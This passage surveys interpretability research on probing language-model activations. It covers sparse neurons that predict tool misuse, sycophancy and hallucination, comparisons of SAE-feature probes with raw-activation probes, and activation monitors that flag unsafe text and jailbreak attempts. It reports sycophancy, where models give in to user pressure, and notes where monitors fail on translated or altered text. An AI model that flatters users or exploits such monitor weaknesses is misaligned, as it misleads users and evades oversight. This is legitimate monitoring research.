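More recent work uses methods similar to those of the 2023 study to detect what a model is about to do, rather than what a text contains. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines three failures in language models that can call outside tools such as search engines: calling a tool when none is suitable, omitting a call when one is needed, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. The six models were four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

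The labels came from the models' own behaviour. For the first two failures, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the model failed in all eight or in none. The probe then used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For wrong arguments, it used the tool call the model had just written.

Across the six models, the detectors' AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 for unnecessary calls, 0.90 to 1.00 for omitted calls and 0.86 to 0.90 for wrong arguments. These detectors use 10 to 110 neurons for unnecessary and omitted calls, and 255 to 742 for wrong arguments. The paper also reports, from a separate search, that as few as 2 to 16 neurons are enough to detect unnecessary calls, with one or two for omitted calls and about 128 for wrong arguments.

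The most informative control replaced the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the random figures averaged over ten draws:

| Failure | Neurons available to the probe | AUC, selected neurons | AUC, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary call | 45 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Omitted call | 55 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Wrong arguments | 152 | 0.841 | 0.801 |
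| Wrong arguments | 11,126 | 0.886 | 0.874 |

Almost any few dozen neurons from the right layers are enough to predict the first two failures, so the particular set that the method picks is not special. The selection is also unstable. When Ke and colleagues refitted the probe with a different random seed, only 12 per cent of the top 100 neurons for unnecessary calls reappeared, compared with 36 per cent for omitted calls and 61 per cent for wrong arguments.

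The high AUCs probably make the task look easier than it is. Dropping the prompts with mixed outcomes removed 22 of the 177 test prompts for unnecessary calls in Qwen3-4B, and those are likely to be the hardest to predict. The model made an unnecessary call on 53 per cent of the prompts that offered no tool, but on only 1 per cent of those that offered an unsuitable one, so a probe that detected only whether the prompt listed a tool would have an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe does much better, but part of its score may come from this difference between the prompts.

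Editing gave a different result from detection. Changing the neurons with the largest probe weights had no more effect on tool calls than the controls did (p = 0.238). Ke and colleagues then edited a far larger set, made up of the 3 per cent of neurons that contribute most to the residual stream on failed runs and the top 3 per cent on correct runs. For unnecessary calls in Qwen3-4B, this set had 13,440 neurons. At each layer, they subtracted the neurons' average contribution on failed runs from their average on correct runs, and added the resulting direction as the model ran.

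| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls when a tool is needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Direction from random neurons, every prompt | 16.7% | 68.0% |
| Direction from selected neurons, every prompt | 0.6% | 51.1% |
| Directions from selected neurons, only when a detector predicts a failure | 3.4% | 91.1% |

Applied to every prompt, the direction made the model less likely to call tools, even when it needed them. The system in the last row avoids this by using the sparse detectors to determine when to intervene, and it adds a second direction that encourages calls when the model is about to omit one. Averaged over the six models, this system cut unnecessary calls from 13.1 to 2.6 per cent and raised correct calls from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent. The small sets of neurons only triggered the interventions, which changed the model's behaviour using directions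 built from thousands of neurons.

### Neurons for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce it in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by retraining only a small part of each model. They trained a probe on SAE features from several layers and used the SAE's decoder to translate the probe's weights into the model's own coordinates. They then selected the 3.2 per cent of coordinates with the largest weights in the smaller model, and 2.8 per cent in the larger one, and fine-tuned only the parameters attached to those coordinates.

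The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they belong to the MLP's input, not to the units after the nonlinearity that Gurnee and colleagues probed, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. The probe's accuracy is also unclear, since the paper gives it as 93 to 100 per cent in one passage and about 80 per cent in another. The sycophantic training examples came from prompts that contained a false belief, while the others came from plain questions. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting the false belief in the prompt, whether or not the answer affirmed it.

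In three of the tests, the model has to choose between a sycophantic answer and a neutral one. The table shows how often it chose the sycophantic answer.

| Subject of the questions | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91% | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 99% | 61% |
| Politics | 50% | 80% | 74% | 86% |

Sycophancy fell on two of the tests and rose on the third, although the paper's text describes a decrease on all three. A model choosing at random would also score 50 per cent, so the smaller model may have stopped responding to the user's opinion or lost the ability to do the task. O'Brien and colleagues didn't retrain a random 3 per cent for comparison. They did try choosing the coordinates with a probe on raw activations, which in the smaller model gave 50 per cent on language research and 54 per cent on philosophy. The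 experiment shows that retraining a small part of a model can change its answers on these tests, but gives little evidence that sycophancy is located in the part they chose.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, worked with actual MLP neurons and didn't train a probe. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, one with a correct premise and one with a wrong premise, and gave each neuron the score

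importance = (effect of the neuron on "No" versus "Yes") × (change in its activation between the prompts)

The first factor comes from the model's weights. A neuron scores highly only if it reacts to the wrong premise and also pushes the answer in either direction. Removing 20 neurons from Qwen3.5-2B reduced the share of conversations in which the model gave in to a user's pressure from 36.7 per cent to zero. That is a large effect for so few neurons, but the test used only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to 11 conversations.

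Removing the neurons also made the model less likely to correct a mistake in a single exchange. Liu and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a "second-guessing" circuit. Abandoning a right answer under pressure and correcting a wrong claim may both depend on these neurons. If so, "sycophancy neuron" is too narrow a name, much as "athlete" was for neurons that respond to a whole sport.

Other researchers locate sycophancy in attention. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses linear probes to look for it in different parts of the model, including individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies "opinion heads" that carry the user's stated view, and tests them by replacing or removing their output. These results are compatible with the neuron studies, because attention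 has to bring the user's opinion to the position where the model answers, and MLP neurons could act on it there. But a neuron that predicts sycophancy may only be responding to the opinion, which affects the answer through other parts of the model.

### Has anyone replicated these results?

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the tool-misuse or sycophancy experiments. The closest work is *H-Neurons* (2025), which tests a related claim. It reports that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict when the model will hallucinate (state something false or unsupported). It also reports that amplifying these neurons generally makes models more compliant, including more willing to agree with incorrect feedback.

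Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Of 348,160 neurons, the sparse probe kept two to nine, depending on the model and the set of questions. In Gemma, AUC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches, so detection replicated but was weak on the last set. As in the tool study, the researchers trained the probe only on clear cases, which here were questions the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

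The causal effect was much smaller. Switching off the nine neurons selected on trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues count this as a confirmed effect because the drop was statistically significant. But if the neurons promoted hallucination, switching them off should have made the answers more accurate. The method kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so the activity of some of the nine may have indicated a correct answer rather than a hallucination, and the experiment didn't separate the two kinds.

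Most of the selected neurons also had close substitutes. Of the 22 neurons chosen across the three sets of questions, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. Resampling the training data also changed the selection. The number of neurons shared by two selections, divided by the number in either or both, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. An L1 penalty tends to keep one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, so one would expect this result if many neurons carry the same signal.

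*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) finds that different neurons predict hallucination in different subject areas and concludes that the underlying mechanisms differ. Given this instability, some of the difference could come from arbitrary selection, but probably not all of it. Cavus and colleagues measured an overlap of only 0 to 0.29 between sets of questions, well below the overlap between resamples of one set.

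The recent studies extend the 2023 study's findings to larger models and to behaviour, and they strengthen its warning about redundancy. It is fairly easy to find a few neurons that predict a behaviour, but showing that they matter more than others requires comparing them with random and correlated neurons. The 2023 study largely lacked these comparisons in its removal experiments.

Researchers can also select neurons by their effect on the output from the start. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether small groups of neurons are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It describes nine neurons for adding a plural "-s", nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying earlier text. The "there is" group has one neuron in each of nine layers, so a probe restricted to a single layer, like those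 of Gurnee and colleagues, could find at most one of them. For each group, the researchers also kept every possible subset of its neurons and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. They ran this test on 100 prompts where the full group had already passed, so it shows which neurons matter when the group works, but not how often the group works.

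## Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes than raw activations?

If each SAE feature matches a concept, a probe for French needs only the French feature, while a dense probe on raw activations has to combine thousands of coordinates that mean little on their own. The SAE probe should therefore be easier to interpret. It won't necessarily be more accurate, because an SAE can't add information to the activations, though it can make the existing information easier for a linear probe to use.

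### Why a gain seemed likely

The best argument that SAE features make better probes is that labelled data is often scarce. A dense probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, learns 3,584 weights. With 100 labelled texts, many settings of those weights fit the labels perfectly but would do badly on new texts. A sparse probe on SAE features might learn only 16 weights.

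The sparse probe first has to find the right features among many thousands, which should be easier because each feature is rarely active. One public SAE for this model has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active on an average token, so a typical feature is active less than once in a thousand tokens. If an unrelated feature is active that rarely and its activations are independent, the chance that it is active on all five of five French texts is below one in 10¹⁵. A handful of examples might therefore be enough to identify a French feature, if one exists.

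Kantamneni and colleagues expected an advantage of this kind and looked for it in conditions where ordinary probes struggle.

### A test on 113 datasets

The study used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a phrase is "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The probes used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where probes on raw activations did best.

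The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models. The total number of features in an SAE hardly affected probe quality, but SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes. The researchers therefore used the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could inspect and k = 128 for accuracy. On nearly every dataset, AUC kept rising as k grew, which counts against the idea that one or two features capture a typical concept.

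Five methods on raw activations served as baselines:

- logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights
- logistic regression on the few directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Comparing many probes invites a familiar mistake. If researchers train dozens of SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method that a practitioner could use:

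1. Train every baseline method, trying ten settings of each.
2. Measure each method's AUC on validation data, which played no part in the training.
3. Pick the method with the highest validation AUC, and record its AUC on the test data.
4. Add the SAE probes to the quiver and repeat.
5. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The difference is what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. It can be negative, as in this invented example:

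| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Adding the SAE probe to the options lowers the practitioner's result from 0.90 to 0.88, because the practitioner picks it over logistic regression.

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

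The procedure is a little unfair to SAEs, because each extra probe adds another chance for one to look good on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe also did worse on average. They picked the layer that suited the baselines, but they picked the SAEs and the values of k partly by looking at test results, which favours the SAEs.

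### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

The same procedure gave no average gain with less data or unbalanced classes. The researchers tried 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and 19 class ratios, from 5 to 95 per cent positive. With very few examples, the procedure often picked an SAE probe, but mainly because several methods tied with perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

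To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. The quiver method relies on validation labels to choose the best probe, and those labels are also noisy here, so they instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 features from the smallest SAE. The SAE probe did no better on average, and it did worse as the noise increased.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the tests with standard, scarce, unbalanced and noisy data on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using a different set of SAEs. The SAE probe did clearly better on a few datasets, but again there was no overall improvement.

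The result for scarce data is the most surprising, because the argument for SAEs was strongest there. One likely reason is that a penalty on squared weights already protects a dense probe from overfitting, so having 3,584 weights is less of a disadvantage than it seems. Another is that the argument depends on the SAE having a feature for the concept. An SAE may well have learned a feature for French, but it is less likely to have one for front-page headlines.

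### When the texts change

Probes often have to work on texts unlike their training data, so Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight of the datasets and tested each on 300 altered examples. They translated the texts in three datasets and, in three others, altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. For the remaining two, they used existing, harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression.

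Two explanations are plausible. The probe might include irrelevant features that happened to match the training labels, or the relevant features might themselves stop working on the new texts. To test the first explanation, the researchers took the eight features with the largest mean differences on each of three datasets. One language model described each feature, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers then built probes from the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on up to eight. If irrelevant features were the problem, the probes with fewer features should do better on the altered texts.

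Pruning the list from eight features to one raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment. On the third task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, pruning almost certainly lowered the AUC by 0.077. Kantamneni and colleagues write in their main text that it "increases" the AUC by that amount, but they conclude from the result that the task needs all eight features, and their appendix lists it as the one task where pruning failed.

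Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost. The features themselves were the bigger problem. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 once the researchers had translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours, but its response depended on the language. A probe that relies on a few such features has little other information to use when they are inactive.

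### Finding mistakes in datasets

SAE features might still help show a researcher what a probe has learned, including things it shouldn't have. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, yet it was active on many sentences labelled "grammatical". Most of these sentences were in fact ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels.

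However, logistic regression on raw activations also revealed the problem, and the same sentence about tobacco was among the mislabelled sentences it flagged most confidently. On the sentences where the models' majority label differed from the original, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature SAE probe and much more accurate than logistic regression. A single feature has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels. But all three probes had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so the single feature must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences.

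Another feature separated human from AI writing in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers also ran logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. SAEs make such checks more convenient because public websites already describe many of their features. These descriptions aren't always right, but they give researchers a starting point.

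### How pooling changes the comparison

Other studies had reported that SAE probes do better. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), found a slight advantage on an artificial dataset about biological weapons. They took the largest value of each SAE feature over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Taking the largest value suits SAE features because one strong activation can show that a concept appeared somewhere in the text.

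Bricken and colleagues also pooled the raw activations they used for comparison, taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens. This makes a weak baseline because the pooled vector may not resemble the activations at any token in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters. They compared SAE probes with baselines in three ways:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Datasets where SAE probes win |
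|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Largest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Pooled SAE probes lost more than half of their apparent advantage once the baselines could also use attention pooling, which doesn't require an SAE. For example, when detecting happiness in tweets, logistic regression on the last token had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.853 for the best pooled SAE probe and 0.851 for the attention probe.

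These percentages come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they sampled 60, but their table of results has 46 rows, and the percentages correspond to one, nine and four wins out of 46. On 21 of the 46, the last-token baseline already had an AUC of at least 0.99, so no other method could do much better. The comparison shows that a weak baseline can make SAEs look better, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how often they help.

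Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They pooled features over tokens, gave the probe all of the SAE's features instead of a selection, and set each feature to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their probes beat raw-activation probes on safety-related datasets, but the raw-activation probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also converted features to ones and zeros, their pooled SAE probes got worse.

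Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, argue that pooling alone does not explain the disagreement, since both groups tested pooled SAE features. The groups differed in whether they gave the raw activations an equally good pooling method. That difference may not fully explain the disagreement either, because the studies also used different data, feature selection and classifiers. To settle the matter, someone would have to vary one of these factors at a time while holding the others constant.

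### A better result in GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested SAE probes on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. They trained their 512,000-feature SAE on 136 billion tokens and then on 7.7 billion from conversations, far more data than most academic groups could afford. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Each SAE probe used 1,000 features and took as input the largest value each feature reached over the text.

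These probes mostly beat a linear probe on the last token's raw activations, but they did worse on film reviews when training data was scarce. Tillman and Mossing think the last token already summarises a review's sentiment, so pooling mainly adds noise. An SAE probe on the last token alone did better on film reviews.

Much of the advantage on the other tasks seems to come from pooling. In Tillman and Mossing's direct comparison, SAE probes on the last token did substantially worse than pooled ones. Replacing the features with their values before the nonlinearity, most of which are nonzero, made no real difference after pooling. This suggests that sparse activations aren't essential to the gain, and that the SAE mainly contributes a large set of directions worth pooling over. Tillman and Mossing did not include an attention-pooled probe on raw activations, the baseline that removed much of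 the advantage in the earlier study.

Prompted probing, which doesn't use an SAE, gave the best results when data was scarce. The researcher adds a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place. This takes extra computation, because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. Adding SAE features to prompted probing brought little further benefit.

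Prompted probes also generalized better to new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and conversations. For a given accuracy on familiar text, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary last-token probes on the new text in all four cases, while SAE probes did worse than the ordinary probes in two.

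Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. According to Tillman and Mossing, Smith's team found little or no benefit from SAE-based classifiers in most settings unless they pooled the features, and their SAE probes also generalised worse. Tillman and Mossing call their own findings broadly consistent with this, though somewhat more favourable to SAEs. Researchers at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and in Kantamneni's group all found that SAE probes tend to do worse on unfamiliar text, but they disagree about performance on familiar text.

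### Do better SAEs make better probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, dating from October 2023 to December 2024, on Gemma-2-2B to see whether the SAEs themselves were limiting the probes. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Developers of new SAEs often use SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). Its sparse-probing test has 36 yes-or-no tasks, each with 4,000 training examples, from eight datasets that include biographies, product reviews, code, news and parliamentary speeches. The test averages each SAE feature over the tokens of a text, picks the features whose averages differ most between the yes and no examples, and fits a logistic regression to them. The score is the regression's accuracy with between 1 and 32 features.

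Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tried to improve this score by changing the activations before they reach the SAE. They measured how a small change at one layer of Gemma-2-2B affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and used this to rank the 2,304 directions of the residual stream by how strongly a change along each one affects the output. They kept the top 1,536 and removed the rest.

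They also designed a new SAE that learns a linear transformation of the activations together with its dictionary. After the transformation, it computes

wⱼ = ReLU(dⱼ · (Wx + b))

for every direction dⱼ in the dictionary, and keeps only the largest values. Every dⱼ has length 1, so a feature can't win just because its vector is longer. The same directions then rebuild the activation.

The new SAE beat the available alternatives on SAEBench at both layers tested. It was only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and an existing design did better at one of the layers in a test with a larger dictionary. Removing directions helped small probes on raw activations but added little when probes used the new SAE.

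SAEBench's comparison with raw activations also favors SAEs, because it limits the raw probe to the same small number of coordinates as the SAE probe, and a few residual-stream coordinates make a poor probe. An SAE that beats this probe provides better coordinates, but it may still lose to a dense probe on the full raw activations. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues report marginal gains on the 113 datasets, which don't support their claim that improved SAEs, including theirs, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues.

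### Huge activations and misleading scores

SAE developers have usually judged their work by how well an SAE rebuilds activations, and this can be misleading. Many language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at certain tokens and coordinates. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in a layer as a result. Let w₁ be that direction's share of the variance. The SAE's total error is then

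total error = w₁ × error along that direction + (1 − w₁) × error on everything else

In GPT-2, the main direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in activations (w₁ = 0.97). An SAE that captures this direction but misses 14 per cent of the remaining variance has a total error of 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4 per cent, so it appears to explain 99.6 per cent of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the main direction, where most of the information about the text is likely to be.

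Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. The error on the remaining variance fell by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. The features with the largest effects on the output also became much more consistent between training runs.

The repair hardly changed the probes' average accuracy, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better probes. Delisle and Tan trained probes with 20 features on four text-classification tasks. For every model, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, though changes on single tasks ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1.

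Massive activations can't easily explain the negative results on the 113 datasets either. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the main direction was typically only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the total error.

### Detecting unsafe text without unsafe examples

All the probes so far learn from labelled examples of the concept. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) instead gave their detectors only safe text and had them flag whatever looked unusual. The unsafe test data included harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

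One of their methods groups the SAE feature vectors of the safe texts into clusters and finds the centre μ of each. It then keeps only the features that are active most often in the safe data. A new text gets the score

s = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

where μ is the nearest centre and the sum covers the features that the method kept. A high score means that the text is far from any familiar group. Another method trains a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster and scores a text by how badly the adjusted SAE rebuilds its activation.

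The table gives the average AUC over five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | Input | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster centre | Raw activations | 0.692 |
| Distance to nearest cluster centre | All SAE features | 0.806 |
| Distance from the mean, adjusted for correlations | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Mixture of Gaussian distributions | Raw activations | 0.903 |
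| Distance to cluster centre | Frequently active SAE features | 0.904 |
| Reconstruction error after adjustment | SAE features chosen for each cluster | 0.909 |

Switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the AUC of the simplest detector from 0.692 to 0.806. But older statistical methods did much better than that on raw activations, and the best SAE method beat them by less than 0.01. The simple detector ignores correlations between coordinates, so better coordinates help it more than they help a method that accounts for correlations.

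A linear probe trained on unsafe examples had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the same models. The gap is wider at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 5 per cent on Llama 3, the best SAE method caught 46 per cent of unsafe texts and the linear probe caught 91 per cent.

The SAE methods did better in a further test, where Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the detectors had never seen. The first method, which can't distinguish unfamiliar text from unsafe text, dropped to an AUC of between 0.27 and 0.75. The researchers then rescaled the scores in each cluster, using 1 per cent of the unsafe texts and 1 per cent of the new harmless ones. This raised the AUC of the two SAE methods to between 0.96 and 0.99 across all six models. With the same correction, the Gaussian mixture on raw activations reached 0.90 to 0.99, but did worse than both SAE methods on five models. The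 supervised probe scored 0.95 to 0.98, slightly below the better SAE method on every model. Part of that lead probably comes from the correction, which used labelled examples of the new harmless text.

### Choosing between them

For a known concept with labelled examples, raw activations are the better default. A dense probe is usually at least as accurate, tends to generalize better to different kinds of text, and doesn't require training an SAE. If the evidence may appear anywhere in a text, attention pooling is worth trying before concluding that an SAE is necessary. Pooled SAE features are still worth testing when a suitable SAE already exists, since they perform best on some tasks.

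SAE features are more useful when nobody has specified the concept in advance. A dense probe needs labels for the concept it detects, while an SAE provides a list of candidate features that a researcher can search for unexpected patterns, such as punctuation that reveals AI writing. Lamsiyah and colleagues also consider SAEs useful for exploratory discovery despite the negative probing results. The value of this exploration depends on whether the features' descriptions are accurate and whether the same features appear when the SAE is retrained.

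## Does a short list of features make a probe's decisions understandable?

To understand a probe's decision, a person needs to know how the probe combines its inputs and what each input means. A sparse probe on SAE features helps with both, because it has few inputs and public websites describe many of the features. But a weighted sum of 128 features is still hard to follow, and a simpler rule is little help if the descriptions of its inputs are wrong.

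### Turning features into a logical rule

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, replace the weighted sum with a short logical formula. Their system, GateWatch, first turns SAE features into yes-or-no answers, or bits. A feature counts as active on a token if its activation exceeds a threshold supplied with the SAE. For each feature, GateWatch then records three bits about the text:

- LAST is 1 if the feature is active on the last token.
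- ANY is 1 if it is active on at least one token.
- COUNT2 is 1 if it is active on at least two tokens.

Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so with 16,384 features per layer this gives about two million bits for each text. GateWatch ranks them by firing asymmetry:

rⱼ = |P(bⱼ = 1 given the concept) − P(bⱼ = 1 without the concept)|

GateWatch ranks bits by mean difference, so a bit that is 1 for 70 per cent of spam messages and 5 per cent of other messages scores 0.65. It keeps the K highest-scoring bits and builds a formula from them using AND, OR, NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each AND, OR or XOR counts as one gate, and the main results use formulas with at most five gates.

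An invented spam detector uses three bits. A is 1 if the message mentions a special offer, B is 1 if it mentions a loan, and C is 1 if it ends with a person's name. The detector flags a message as spam when "(A or B) and not C" is true.

| A | B | C | A or B | (A or B) and not C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
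| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that a linear probe can apply the same rule, by flagging any message where A + B − 2C is at least 1. But no linear probe can express "exactly one of A and B". Suppose one could, with weights u and v and a constant c, flagging a message when uA + vB + c is at least 0. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

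- neither bit is 1: c < 0
- only A is 1: u + c ≥ 0
- only B is 1: v + c ≥ 0
- both bits are 1: u + v + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2c ≥ 0, but adding the first and last gives u + v + 2c < 0, so the four conditions can't all hold.

GateWatch can express such rules but is likely to miss them. If A and B are each 1 in half of all texts, independently, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1, then each bit is 1 in half of the texts with the concept and half of those without. Both bits therefore have a firing asymmetry of zero, and GateWatch would probably discard them before building a formula. Spanioli and David acknowledge that ranking bits one at a time can miss useful combinations.

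### Three ways to build the formula

GateWatch can *compile* a formula from an ordinary probe. It trains a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the selected bits and rounds the weights to whole numbers on a common scale. Software for designing computer chips then converts this classifier into a network of gates that gives exactly the same answers. The network is usually far too big to read. Those that Spanioli and David compiled from probes on layer 20 had 6,157 gates on average.

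GateWatch therefore prunes the network. It tries replacing each gate's output with 0, with 1 or with one of the gate's own inputs, makes the replacements that reduce validation accuracy the least, and simplifies what remains. A single replacement can make a whole branch unnecessary. In one example from the paper, pruning reduces a network of seven gates to a single OR gate.

GateWatch can also search for a formula by trying many candidates and favouring short ones that fit the data. The third option is to train a network of adjustable gates. A gate's two input bits have four possible combinations, and the gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. Each node starts as a weighted blend of all 16. Training adjusts the weights, and each node then keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

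GateWatch picks the final formula by its accuracy on about 100 validation examples. At that sample size, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of four percentage points, so quite different formulas can have accuracies too close to tell apart. In an earlier experiment on ten tasks, the best of the three methods averaged 78.3 per cent, but at least one of the three formulas was right on 91.8 per cent of examples. The methods made different mistakes, so the formula that a reader sees may be one of several that work about equally well.

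### What the short rules cost

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 of the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. The formulas from the search method did best, using 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average.

| Probe | Activations available | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best raw-activation probe for each task | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Logistic regression on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
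| SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| GateWatch | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |

GateWatch comes within 1.17 points of the SAE probe, which selects 265 features on average. The difference is not statistically significant, and GateWatch matches or beats the SAE probe on 10 of the 24 tasks. However, GateWatch could use 42 layers and every token, while the other probes could use only one layer and one token. When GateWatch is limited in the same way, it trails the SAE probe by 7.64 points. The other probes might also improve with more layers and tokens, so the loss from using a short rule is probably larger than 1.17 points.

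The loss in accuracy comes from using so few features, not from the logical form. When Spanioli and David gave the same bits to logistic regression, decision trees and two other classifiers, mean accuracy was between 80.39 and 80.61 per cent. A person could therefore read four weights instead of a formula, with almost no loss in accuracy. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand the weights or the formula better.

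Using few bits also limits any classifier, because texts with different labels can have the same bit values. Four bits have only 16 possible combinations. In a task about sadness in tweets, 95 per cent of the examples had a combination of the top eight bits that occurred with both labels, so no rule based on those bits could classify all of those examples correctly. With 128 bits, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent, but only 7 per cent of the test examples had a combination that had appeared in training.

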